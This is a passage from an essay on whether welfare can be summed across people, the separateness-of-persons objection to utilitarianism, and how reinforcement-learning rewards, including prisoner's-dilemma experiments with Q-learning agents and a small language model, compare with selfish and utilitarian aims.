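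Plan B gives (6, 5), a total of 11. An invented Plan D gives (9.5, 1.5), which has the same total. Subtracting 6 from Ann's numbers and 1.5 from Bob's leaves (0, 3.5) for B and (3.5, 0) for D, so B and D are equally good. But Plan A is better than D for both people, so A is better than B. With more people, the proof sorts each list from best off to worst off, subtracts, and repeats until only zeros remain.

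The third condition matters most. It excludes the judge who cares only about the worst-off person, since adding 100 to Bob's numbers changed her choice. Excluding her is reasonable if nobody can tell whether Ann or Bob is better off. If people can tell, they have no obvious reason to ignore it, and someone who thinks the worse off deserve priority will reject the condition. Anonymity is also harder to justify when the zeros are arbitrary. If Bob's 0 is agony and Ann's 0 is mild boredom, changing (4, 0) to (0, 4) doesn't simply swap their levels of welfare. But this objection also depends on comparing those levels.

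Summing can still be justified when people's levels of welfare are comparable. Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that, with three or more people, the plain sum follows from anonymity, continuity, a stronger Pareto principle, a form of separability, and the requirement that the ranking stay the same when everyone's zero and unit of welfare change in the same way. Separability here means that people unaffected by a choice don't influence which option is better. Without the requirement on zeros and units, the other conditions also allow summing any continuous, increasing function of welfare, such as its square root.

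Summing square roots fails that condition. It ranks Plan B above Plan A, by 4.69 to 4.58, but adding 10 to everyone's number puts Plan A ahead, by 7.94 to 7.87. A prioritarian who uses square roots therefore needs a meaningful zero even when the population is fixed. Blackorby and colleagues consider it an important advantage of utilitarianism that it needs less information. That is certainly a practical advantage, but being easier to apply is weak evidence that a rule is right.

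They also prove that the sum follows from weak Pareto and incremental equity, without assuming anything about what the scales measure. Incremental equity requires an extra unit of welfare to be equally good whoever receives it. But this implies that moving a unit from Bob to Ann makes an outcome neither better nor worse, which is close to the theorem's conclusion.

### Whether there is a sum of welfare

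These theorems rank outcomes by totals, but they do not establish that Plan A's total of 12 is an amount of anything. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, compares welfare to temperature. Two objects at 2°C do not have a combined temperature of 4°C. The 4 is the sum of their differences from the freezing point of water. Likewise, a common unit makes it meaningful to add Ann's gain of 4 to Bob's loss of 3 when Plan A replaces Plan B, but not to add their welfare levels of 10 and 2 under Plan A.

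The sum of two rods' lengths represents the length of the rod made by laying them end to end. Nebel looks for a similar way of combining the things that are good for people, and finds that every candidate depends on a disputed claim.

One could add Ann's welfare to Bob's by treating their lives as parts of a single longer life. This would require welfare to add up over time, so anyone who accepts Velleman's examples about the shape of a life would have to reject the sum across persons too. It would also imply that enough extra years of oyster-like existence outweigh any excellent life.

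Another possible method is to put lives side by side in a population and measure what increases as lives are added. If that is the goodness of the population, the method works only if total utilitarianism is true, so egalitarians who say they care about total welfare as well as equality could not use it. If it is the amount of welfare in the population, the method assumes that such an amount exists.

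Nebel also imagines one person living Ann's life and then Bob's, with no memory of the earlier life. Some theories of personal identity rule this out. And if welfare added up in this way, living the same good life repeatedly would always be better than living it once, but a person could reasonably think her life good without wanting to repeat it.

Nebel's last proposal combines facts instead of lives. It starts with facts that are good or bad for someone in the most basic way, such as the fact that she is happy today. The shape of a life causes less trouble for this proposal, because "her life went downhill" can be a further fact with its own value. To add Ann's welfare to Bob's, Nebel looks for facts that would be equally good for a single person and would not interact. He doubts that such facts always exist, especially if the most important goods consist in how the parts of a life fit together.

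He ends up undecided. For the robot's three plans, the question makes no practical difference, because adding up gains and losses ranks them the same way. The question does matter to someone who thinks a larger population can be better because it contains more welfare.

### The two sets of conditions compared

Harsanyi's theorem resembles the result of Bowling and colleagues about rewards. Both start with preferences or rankings that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, add another condition, and end with a sum. But they require different things:

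| | One agent's rewards over time | Different people's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings that must satisfy the axioms | One, which belongs to the agent or its designers | One for each person, and one for what is good overall |
| Further condition that produces a sum | The condition on time | The Pareto principle for gambles |
| Condition for equal weights | A discount of 1 | Impartiality |
| What the numbers must measure | Nothing beyond the preferences | Welfare |

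*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* derives sums over time from separability and stationarity. Stationarity means that putting the same day in front of two possible futures doesn't change which is better. It ensures that the same function applies to every day, apart from the discount. Anonymity similarly ensures that the same function applies to every person, but it allows no discount. An agent can count tomorrow's reward at 0.9 of today's and still satisfy every condition for adding its rewards, whereas a ranking that counts Bob's welfare at 0.9 of Ann's violates anonymity.

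The designers' own preferences set the exchange rate between Monday's reward and Tuesday's, but Ann's preferences about her own life and Bob's about his don't determine how much of her welfare is worth giving up for his. If the designers want the robot to maximize total welfare, they have to supply the rate between Ann and Bob themselves. They could reward it for Ann's number plus Bob's, for ten times Ann's plus Bob's, or for Ann's plus ten times Bob's. The robot can properly add the resulting rewards over time in each case, so meeting the conditions for adding them doesn't show which choice, if any, measures total welfare.

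## Compensation within one life and between lives

Suppose Ann's welfare and Bob's have a common unit, and a unit counts equally whoever gets it. Some philosophers still think it wrong to trade one person's welfare against another's as freely as a person trades off her own welfare at different times. The usual illustration is a visit to the dentist. One of Ann's teeth will ache badly next week unless a dentist drills it today. The drilling will reduce her welfare by 2 units but prevent a loss of 10, so she goes.

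Now suppose that drilling one of Bob's teeth would somehow prevent Ann's toothache instead. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, quotes the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who saw no difference in principle. People sensibly put up with the dentist to avoid a toothache, so Smart asked why it would be irrational to inflict the same pain on Jones if nothing else could save Robinson from one. Compared with doing nothing, the two appointments have these effects:

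| | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dentist drills Ann's tooth | −2 + 10 = 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The dentist drills Bob's tooth | 10 | −2 | 8 |

The totals are the same, but only Ann is compensated for her pain. When the dentist drills her tooth, she also gets the benefit, whereas nothing later in Bob's life makes up for the pain of having his drilled.

Consent doesn't seem to explain the difference between Ann's case and Bob's, although Ann chose her appointment and Bob presumably didn't. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a case in which nobody consents. Someone must decide whether to impose a hardship on a child that will bring a greater benefit either to the same child in adult life or to the child's younger brother. Most people think it matters who benefits. If the child benefits later, the hardship is at least not unfair. A utilitarian could reply that hardships are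 easier to bear when they are for one's own good, so Parfit makes the child too young to take comfort from that. This leaves disagreement only about whether it matters who benefits.

### Rawls, Nozick and Nagel

Rawls thinks people arrive at utilitarianism most naturally by applying to society a principle that suits one person. A person balances her losses now against her gains later, and it seems that a society could likewise balance some members' losses against other members' gains. Utilitarians have often taken this step by imagining a spectator who is impartial and perfectly sympathetic. The spectator feels everyone's desires as if they were her own, then looks for the arrangement that best satisfies them overall, as a shopper does with a limited budget. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

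This is partly a claim about how people come to be utilitarians, and it doesn't refute anyone who became one in another way. Rawls allows that there are other ways, and *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner 2023) makes this its first reply. Harsanyi's theorem, for example, starts from how good each gamble is for each person and doesn't use a spectator.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, rejects the step from sacrifices within one life to sacrifices between lives. People diet, save for old age and go to the dentist for their own greater good. Nozick argues that people cannot likewise be made to sacrifice for the good of society, because society is not a being with a good of its own. There are only individual people, and using one of them for the sake of others harms him and benefits them. He "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

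Thomas Nagel explored a similar idea in 1970. McKerlie (1988), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, quotes him as finding some plausibility in the "extremely strict position" that one person's gain can never compensate another for a sacrifice.

These versions share an argument:

1. A person may rightly accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain later, because the gain compensates her.
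2. A gain to one person does not compensate anyone else for a loss.
3. A group is not a further being that its members' gains could compensate.
4. Without compensation, the fact that a gain is larger is not enough to justify imposing a loss.
5. Therefore, the fact that one person's gain is larger is not enough to justify imposing a loss on another.

The three philosophers draw different conclusions from the argument. Nozick infers that nobody may use force against a person for others' benefit, Rawls that inequalities are just only if they help the worst off, and Nagel that helping the worst off takes priority. Nozick would say that many of the taxes Rawls's principle calls for violate rights, so the argument can at most count against utilitarianism, and choosing a replacement for it requires further argument.

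### Outweighing without compensation

Premise 2 is hard to deny. Parfit accepts it, except that he thinks benefits to people we love can compensate us. He denies that the conclusion follows, because compensating someone is different from having enough reason to burden them. Compensating Bob means giving him something in return for his pain. A utilitarian can admit that Bob gets nothing in return and still hold that Ann's relief outweighs his pain, because 10 is more than 2.

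This reply doesn't require a social entity either. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981), a collection about Nozick's book, points out that most people think it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one. They can believe this without imagining the ten as a single creature.

By 1977 Nagel had doubts about the argument. In *The Justification of Equality*, he objects that Rawls never explains why it is unacceptable to add up the experiences of many people. The idea that more good is better than less has some appeal of its own, whether or not anyone reached it by starting with a single person. Nagel thinks compensation explains why someone who already cares about fair distribution should apply that concern to whole lives rather than to the separate days of one life, but gives no reason to care about distribution in the first place.

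Rival theories also impose losses without compensation. Chappell and Meissner give the example of taxing people with high incomes to help people in need. This is a good objection to premise 4 as it stands, but critics of utilitarianism can narrow the premise. As Parfit notes, they usually object only to burdening someone for "mere" benefits to others, where the only justification is that the total goes up. They can support the tax because the recipients are worse off than the taxpayers. But the taxpayers get no more in return than Bob did, so a view about fairness justifies the tax, and the absence of compensation is no longer a large part of their case against utilitarianism.

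Rawls has a separate argument for his view of fairness. Rawls (1971) argues that people choosing principles behind the veil of ignorance would each want to protect their own interests, so none would have a reason to accept a lasting loss just to make the total larger. A utilitarian can reply that if each of them has an equal chance of being anyone, the principle that maximizes welfare also maximizes each person's expected welfare. Rawls doesn't let them assume equal chances. Nagel observes that this restriction helps ensure that the number of people on each side doesn't count, which is the point in dispute.

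Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, splits the charge into an objection to adding up people's gains and losses when judging which outcome is better and an objection to adding them up when deciding what one ought to do. Someone could think five deaths are worse than one and still refuse to kill one person to save five. Nozick wants a conclusion about what one ought to do. But McKerlie reads Nozick's argument as a claim about outcomes, that others' gains never compensate for one person's loss, and points out that this wouldn't show why killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing.

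### People as interchangeable

Critics also complain that utilitarians treat people as containers for welfare. Chappell and Meissner describe Connie, who has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoned people. She sees that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, and is plainly wrong to feel as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens.

Chappell answers that Connie has misunderstood her own theory. A utilitarian can hold that each person's good is a separate good with equal weight. Connie should then feel torn, and she should regret the death of the person she doesn't save even though she did nothing wrong. Chappell compares her to an art lover who would smother a fire with one painting to save five others and would still mourn the one. In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell goes further and argues that the separateness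 of persons favours adding welfare across them. On this view, giving each victim full weight requires judging five people's deaths by torture to be five times as bad as one person's.

A utilitarian who values each person separately can explain why it is regrettable to kill someone and immediately replace them with another person who will be just as happy. That accounts for how a utilitarian should feel, but it is less help with Nozick's question of whether the killing is all right. The total and the pattern of welfare stay the same, so a ranking by totals still ranks the two outcomes equally.

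### Many small gains against one great loss

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a football match. The station can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting the broadcast. If the hour lowers Jones's welfare by 1,000 units and the interruption lowers each viewer's by 0.01, leaving him there produces the higher total once there are more than 100,000 viewers. Most people think the number of viewers is irrelevant.

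Parfit suggested that Jones matters more because he is so much worse off than the viewers. This is a form of prioritarianism, which still adds welfare across persons, and Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that such a view is compatible with the separateness of persons. But prioritarianism doesn't fully capture the intuition about Jones, because if his pain counts a hundred times over, the broadcast should continue once there are more than ten million viewers. It also isn't obvious that the problem comes from adding across lives. Temkin, who thinks that simple adding can fail within a life too, would presumably doubt that enough tiny pleasures could compensate one person for a great agony.

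Nagel instead proposes comparing people one pair at a time. He imagines a parent who can move either to a city, where their disabled child will get treatment, or to a suburb, where their healthy child will flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel still thinks it more urgent to help the disabled child, and no less urgent if there are two healthy children. But he can't believe that numbers never count. If the choice is between relieving severe hardship for a few people and slightly less severe hardship for very many, he thinks the many may have the better claim.

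Parfit also argued against refusing to add small gains. Suppose someone would always give one person an extra year of life rather than give everyone else an extra minute. A year has 525,600 minutes. In a community of 1,051,200 people, suppose this choice is made once for each person. Choosing the year every time gives everyone one extra year, while choosing the minutes every time gives everyone 1,051,199 extra minutes, which is one minute short of two years.

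That is a convincing case against the rule as a standing policy, but it is weaker against a single choice. If the choice is repeated until everyone has given up a year, each person gets nearly two years in return, so the people who lose are also the people who gain. If the choice arises only once, one person gives up a year and gets nothing. Chappell and Meissner reply that the value of each round doesn't depend on the others, so if making the choice a million times is better, making it once must be better too. A critic who cares about compensation has a reason to deny that the rounds are independent in this way, because on that view it matters what else each person receives.

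*Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation* (Gustafsson 2021) shows that one can reach the utilitarian ranking without comparing one group's combined welfare with another's. The conditions are close to those in d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem, and each concerns only swaps between two people or what each individual gains or loses. Suppose the robot can give one person a benefit of 4 or two others a benefit of 3 each. By steps like those in that theorem, (4, 0, 0) is as good as (2, 2, 0), which is as good as (0, 2, 2), which is worse than (0, 3, 3). Someone who disagrees will probably reject the first comparison, since (4, 0, 0) is more unequal than (2, 2, 0). That is reasonable, but the disagreement is then about equality, and objecting to adding as such is not enough to block the conclusion.

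### How deep the line between lives is

Parfit denies what both sides have assumed so far, that it is a deep fact whether two experiences belong to the same person. On his Reductionist View, a person's existence involves nothing beyond a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. He compares people to nations. A nation exists, but its existence consists in its citizens living and acting together on its territory, and there is no further fact about whether it is still the same nation. The psychological connections within a life, such as memories and intentions, also come in degrees. Ann has many connections to herself next week and far fewer to herself at age five.

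Parfit reasons that if what unites a life is less deep than most of us suppose, so is what divides one life from another. Suppose a doctor can relieve the suffering of only one of two people, and can do more for the one who has suffered less in the past. An egalitarian may choose the other patient. But hardly anyone would let more people suffer today to even out the suffering between two nations' histories. Someone who accepts Parfit's view of persons may likewise decide to relieve as much suffering as possible. On this account, utilitarians may be treating each person as less of a unit, rather than merging everyone into one giant person, as Rawls charged.

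The same premise can also lead away from utilitarianism. If the adult is in some ways like a different person from the child, then perhaps it is unfair to burden the child for the adult's benefit. Parfit describes this as giving principles of fairness more scope, and contrasts it with giving them less weight:

| | Ann's pain, her relief next week | A child's hardship, the same person's benefit as an adult | Bob's pain, Ann's relief |
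|---|---|---|---|
| Common view | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| More scope for fairness | Fair | Unfair, at least in part | Unfair |
| No weight for fairness | Right if the total rises | Right if the total rises | Right if the total rises |

An extreme version of the middle row makes even Ann's own appointment doubtful. Perhaps a benefit at one time could compensate for a burden at another only if identity involved a deep further fact, and there is no such fact. Compensation would then have to be simultaneous, as when a magnificent view makes up for the freezing wind on a mountain. A principle of equality would apply to people's experiences at each moment and would mainly require relieving the worst ones. Parfit thinks it is defensible either to accept this position or to reject it. In later comments, Parfit (1986) treated compensation within a life and compensation between people as equally problematic.

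Nagel argues that a view about identity can affect only the scope of fairness, because it determines the size of the units we distribute among but not how much distribution matters. Parfit replies that when we change our minds about the facts, it is often reasonable to change how much weight we give a principle based on them, and that Nagel would have to show why this case is different. That seems right, but it gives utilitarians little support, because Parfit claims only that their view is more plausible than it would be if personal identity were a deep fact, and he doesn't say how much more. Anyone who uses his argument to defend freer trade-offs between lives also has to explain why it shouldn't restrict trade-offs within a life.

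### Rewards that stand for different people

A reward maximizer that gives up reward today for more tomorrow is in the same position as Ann at her own appointment. Suppose the care robot spends most of Monday charging its battery and mapping the house, so it completes one task instead of four. On Tuesday it completes nine instead of four. Its return is 10 instead of 8. Adding these rewards does not merge different persons, because all the rewards belong to one agent, whether or not that agent has any welfare.

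If the designers instead set the robot's reward to the combined change in Ann's and Bob's welfare, drilling either one's tooth returns 8. The robot may know whose tooth it was, because the state can include that, but this doesn't affect the return. Nobody could tell from the 8 whether anyone had lost. If Rawls's charge is sound, it applies to the designers' formula for a single reward, before the robot adds up rewards over time.

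The problem can arise even when the formula isn't utilitarian. When the robot earned 1 for each task, its reward didn't show Bob's loss under Plan A either.

Designers who take the objection seriously can write it into the reward. They could store each person's running total in the state and deduct 20 whenever someone ends the episode worse off than if the robot had done nothing. Drilling Ann's tooth still returns 8, but drilling Bob's now returns 8 − 20 = −12. A large enough benefit could still outweigh this deduction, as it could the one for entering Bob's bedroom, so Nozick would still want a filter.

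### Thousands of episodes at once

It is harder to say what belongs to one agent during training. Engineers can't usually calculate an expected return exactly, so they run many episodes, often thousands of them in parallel, and use the average:

J(π) ≈ (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

Suppose they simulate 1,000 copies of the care robot. If the copies rush, 900 episodes return 10 and the 100 that end in a crash return −40, for an average of 5. If the copies are careful, every episode returns 4. Training will favour rushing. But nothing later in those 100 episodes makes up for the crash, and no copy remembers the others.

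One answer is that there is a single agent because all the episodes share one policy. On this account, the average estimates the value of one gamble, and its justification comes from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms about risk rather than from the condition on adding over time. A gambler who loses isn't compensated either, but she had a chance of winning. The comparison is imperfect because only one result of an ordinary gamble happens, whereas all thousand episodes do.

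Rawls discusses a thought experiment of Nagel's that offers a closer comparison. Someone is about to split into many people, each with separate experiences and memories, and must choose principles for the society they will form. This person will become all of them, so the choice involves no gamble over which one to become. McKerlie reports that Nagel thought one would choose Rawls's principles. Rawls finds it unclear what anyone would choose, but he thinks maximizing total welfare no longer seems the natural answer.

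Parfit imagines dividing into two people after years of luxury, with each then getting less than a fair share. If he survives as one of them and the other, Lefty, is a new person, the earlier luxury makes up for Parfit's smaller share. Lefty seems to remember the luxury but never enjoyed it, so one can reasonably hold that nothing compensates him. The crashed robots have even less of a link to the successful ones than Lefty has to the luxury, because they lack even apparent memories. They share a policy and a reward function with the successful robots. The shared reward function gives all their returns the same unit, which Ann and Bob lacked, but a common unit doesn't compensate the robots that crashed.

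The thousand episodes therefore belong to one agent in the engineers' sense, but to many if a single agent must be able to enjoy the later gain from a loss it bears. For the simulated care robot, this makes no moral difference, since a return of −40 is only a score and there is no reason to think that a crash is bad for the copy. If each copy had welfare, the average would offset some copies' losses with others' gains, and the objection would apply even though every copy ran the same policy. Parfit thinks that some questions about identity are empty, because we can know all the facts and still find no answer. It may be an empty question whether the copies are "really" one agent, since we already know that they share a policy and have separate memories.

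## Impartiality: whose good the agent pursues

If copies of a robot run a thousand episodes and a hundred copies crash, the average return doesn't depend on which hundred. Similarly, without discounting, a reward of 4 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday gives the same return as 1 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday. This resembles the impartiality of utilitarianism, which counts an outcome as equally good whether Ann or Bob gets the larger share of welfare. But an agent can be impartial between days without being impartial between people, and vice versa.

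### Swapping days and swapping people

Suppose the care robot's reward each day is Ann's welfare on that day, and Bob's welfare doesn't count. Under Plan C, Ann's welfare is 6 on the day of her outing and 0 on the other, so the return is 6 whichever day she goes out. Under Plan A, Ann gets 10 over the two days and Bob gets 2, so the return is 10. If Ann and Bob traded places, the return would drop to 2.

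Suppose the reward is Ann's welfare plus Bob's, the discount factor is 0.9, and the total is 8 on the first day and 2 on the second. The return is 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.8. Swapping the days lowers it to 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2. If Ann and Bob instead swap welfare levels within each day, the return stays at 9.8, because each day's total is unchanged.

| Daily reward | Swaps that never change the return, with no discount | Swaps that never change the return, with a discount of 0.9 |
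|---|---|---|
| Ann's welfare | Days | None |
| Ann's welfare plus Bob's | Days and people | People |

More generally, let a₁ and b₁ be Ann's and Bob's welfare on the first day, and let the reward be some function g of the two. The undiscounted return is

G = g(a₁, b₁) + g(a₂, b₂) + …

Swapping two days only reorders the terms, so it can't affect G, but swapping Ann and Bob turns g(a, b) into g(b, a), which may change the result, depending on the function the designers chose.

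### Sidgwick on prudence and benevolence

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, states a separate axiom for each symmetry. The axiom of prudence is that the future, simply as the future, matters no less and no more than the present. It rules out caring less about tomorrow merely because it comes later, but it allows someone to prefer a present good because it is more certain, and so permits some uses of discounting. If the robot has a one in ten chance of breaking down for good each night, its expected undiscounted return equals the return it would have with a discount factor of 0.9 and no breakdowns.

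The other axiom is that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Sidgwick combines this with the claim that a rational being should aim at good in general, and infers a duty of benevolence. This duty requires each person to give anyone else's good as much regard as her own, unless the other person's good is smaller, or harder to know or bring about.

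Sidgwick reaches both axioms by considering how parts relate to a whole. One person's good consists of the goods of successive moments, and universal good consists of the goods of individuals. But he doesn't derive the second axiom from the first. He notes that rational egoism, as commonly understood, already implies the axiom of prudence. An egoist can therefore be impartial between the moments of her own life while ignoring everyone else's.

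Sidgwick defines an egoist as someone who estimates how much pleasure and pain each available action will bring him, and chooses the one with the greatest surplus of pleasure. If we replace "pleasure" with "reward" and "pain" with "negative reward", this is almost a definition of a reward maximizer. Sidgwick calls the egoist's view egoistic hedonism and contrasts it with universalistic hedonism, the only view he calls utilitarianism.

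Sidgwick gives several reasons why people often treated egoistic hedonism and utilitarianism as closely related. Both judge actions as means to an end, and both take that end to be the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. In a reasonably well-ordered society they also recommend much the same conduct, since most social duties serve a person's own interests. The first two reasons also largely explain why a reward maximizer looks like a utilitarian.

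Sidgwick thought that utilitarianism was closer in practice to ordinary moral rules than to egoism, although ordinary morality lets people pursue their own happiness within limits and utilitarianism seems to require them to subordinate it constantly to the common good. He imagined asking a "plain man" whether it would be right to seek his own happiness by sacrificing someone else's greater happiness, with no gain to anybody else, and expected a firm no. In the equivalent case, the robot whose reward is Ann's welfare would take 10 units from Bob to give Ann 1, because its return would rise by 1.

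### Whether the reward is the agent's own good

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make a similar distinction within reinforcement learning. Textbooks often present an agent as pursuing its own goal and maximizing its own reward. For illustration, Knoks and Slavkovik take this at face value and treat the reward function as the agent's self-interest. An action is then good for the agent if its reward is positive and bad if its reward is negative. An action with a negative reward can still be the prudent one if it belongs to the best policy, as Ann's trip to the dentist did.

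Knoks and Slavkovik hold that morality is a separate standard with a similar structure, and that what is best for an agent can be morally bad. The natural way to represent morality, they argue, is therefore with its own reward function. They use this idea to assess existing systems, including a Pac-Man agent that learned from demonstrations to avoid eating ghosts, which its designers treated as the ethical constraint. The rewards it inferred mixed points from the game with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik object that none of the system's functions represents morality alone, so there is no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral.

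The objection is less convincing if the morality in question is utilitarianism. A utilitarian deciding whether to give up her seat on a bus counts her own comfort in the same sum as everyone else's, so for her, mixing self-interest with other people's interests is a mistake only if the weights are wrong.

Having a distinct ethical function isn't enough either. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss another system, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake three people a cake or to kill them, so it asks a companion. The agent's "true" ethical function gives a reward of 1 for baking if baking is right, and 3 for killing if killing is right. They count the distinct function as a strength of the design but find the design's moral theory very odd.

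Taking the textbooks literally outside an illustration creates another problem. Suppose the robot's reward is Ann's welfare plus Bob's. If a reward function always represents the agent's self-interest, this robot is an egoist whose interests consist entirely of other people's good. By the same reasoning, the woman who gave her brother a kidney was selfish because she did what she preferred. Sidgwick's egoist has a good of his own that can conflict with other people's. Unless a high reward makes things go better for the robot, it has no such good, and it is like an egoist only in that it plans as a prudent person does.

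### A test with the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem from game theory, shows the difference between the two kinds of reward. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
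|---|---|---|
| Own payoff from cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Own payoff from defecting | 5 | 1 |
| Sum of payoffs from cooperating | 6 | 5 |
| Sum of payoffs from defecting | 5 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma where each agent's reward is its own payoff, defecting is better whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets a payoff of 1. If each agent's reward is instead the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating is better whatever the other does, so both cooperate and each gets a payoff of 3. The two pairs of agents maximize reward equally well and differ only in their reward functions.

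An agent that defects need not be selfish in the ordinary sense. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a robot, the payoffs are the two people's welfare, and each robot's reward is its owner's welfare. Both robots will defect, although neither benefits, because each is partial to its owner, as a lawyer is to a client.

Cooperating doesn't establish impartiality either. Suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times the other's. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 + 3w and defecting gives 5, so cooperating is better if w is more than 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5w and defecting gives 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w is more than 1/4. An agent with w = 0.7 will therefore always cooperate, even though it gives the other's payoff less weight than its own. But it would refuse to give up 8 so that the other gains 10, because 0.7 × 10 is only 7, while an impartial agent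 would accept.

Games also differ in how much concern for others they require. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) analyses this with a standard measure of how strongly a game's payoffs encourage selfish behaviour.

### Learning agents with selfish and utilitarian rewards

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) ran this kind of test with agents that learned how to play. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent got a reward of 3 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got 1. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times. The agents could see what both had done in the previous round. They chose at random at first and gradually came to rely on what they had learned.

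All of them used the same learning rule, called Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α was 0.01 and the discount γ was 0.9. For a selfish agent, r was its own payoff, and for a utilitarian agent, r was the sum of both payoffs.

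By the end, selfish agents defected against every type of opponent. Pairs of utilitarian agents cooperated in all 100 runs. When a utilitarian agent met a selfish one, the utilitarian cooperated and the selfish agent defected every time.

Tennant and colleagues describe the utilitarian agents as easy to exploit. But in any single round, a utilitarian agent that cooperates with a defector is doing what its reward favours. Cooperating gives the agent 1 and the defector 4, a total of 5, while defecting would give each of them 2, a total of 4. The agent's reward depends only on the total, so its smaller share doesn't count against cooperating.

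The utilitarian agent could have done better over many rounds by playing tit for tat, which means copying the opponent's previous move. With a discount of 0.9, a selfish opponent would then get 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 by always cooperating, but only 4 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 22 by always defecting. A selfish agent that learned this would cooperate, and the two agents' total reward would rise from 5 a round to 6. The utilitarian agents had enough memory to play tit for tat but didn't learn to, so their policy fell short of what a far-sighted utilitarian would do, even though their reward function was utilitarian.

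Other agents in the study cooperated just as reliably under different reward rules. One type lost 5 whenever it defected against an agent that had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise got 0. Another got 5 whenever it cooperated, regardless of anyone's payoff. Neither reward involves a sum of payoffs, but these agents and the utilitarian ones always cooperated with each other in all three games. Even selfish agents sometimes cooperated when they had less to gain from defecting. In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gives each agent 5 and defecting against a cooperator gives only 4, they ended up cooperating with the utilitarian agents in more than half of the runs.

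The experiments are good evidence that changing the reward can turn the same learner from a defector into a cooperator. They are only weak evidence that any particular agent is impartial, because with these payoffs an agent has reason to cooperate in each round as long as it gives the other's payoff more than half the weight it gives its own.

### The same rewards with a language model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied the same method to Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google language model with about two billion parameters. The prompt gave the model a table of payoffs and the previous moves, and asked it to choose "action1" or "action2". It didn't mention cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma, because the model might have memorized how people discuss them. This time each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected,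 the defector received 4 and the other player received 0.

The researchers trained separate versions for 1,000 episodes each, and repeated each kind of training with five random seeds. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit for tat. The prompt always asked for the action that would achieve the highest possible score, but the rewards differed:

| Reward in training | What the model learned |
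|---|---|
| Its own payoff | To defect |
| Sum of both payoffs | To cooperate |
| −3 for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never to defect against a cooperator, and usually to cooperate |

All versions also lost 6 for any answer other than the two permitted actions. In another experiment, the reward was the model's own payoff for the first 500 episodes and the sum of payoffs for the next 500. The model partly unlearned its selfish play during the second half, and in later tests it behaved much like a model trained on the sum from the start.

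The most informative tests used games with other payoffs and new names for the actions. The model trained on the sum of payoffs cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs or its opponent's last move. This kept the total high in most of the games, but the model did badly by the utilitarian standard in one game where getting the highest total required defection. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always raises the total, taught it to cooperate regardless of the goal behind its reward. Turner made the same point about a robot that picks up trash, arguing that training on a reward can produce a habit that accompanies the reward without an aim of maximizing it.

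Gemma2-2b-it is very small by current standards, and a larger model might have worked out that the new game called for defection. But the evidence for broader learning is weak. The model couldn't adjust when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training. *MoralReason* (2025), a later paper on training language models to make moral decisions, argues that the training and test games are too similar to provide much evidence of generalization.

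A utilitarian reward also needs more information than a selfish one. Tennant and colleagues point out that the system has to observe both players' payoffs, or estimate them reliably, whereas the rule against betraying a cooperator requires only the opponent's last move. The payoffs in a game are given in advance, but someone would have to find out how well off Bob is before the care robot's reward could include his welfare.

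### Rewards shared by a team

Giving every agent the same reward removes any conflict between their goals. A single planner who controls all of them can then treat the team as one agent whose actions are combinations of the members' actions. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that agents that learn independently can't be treated as one agent in this way, because several combinations may be equally good and the agents may not settle on the same one.

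Suppose the lone defector in the first prisoner's dilemma gets 7 instead of 5. The sums are now 6 if both agents cooperate, 2 if both defect and 7 if exactly one defects. A planner can pick either agent to be the defector. Two independent agents have to work out which of them it should be, and if both defect, the sum is only 2. Impartial agents are indifferent about which of them defects, because swapping who gets 7 and who gets 0 doesn't change the total. Selfish agents aren't indifferent, because each would rather have the 7.

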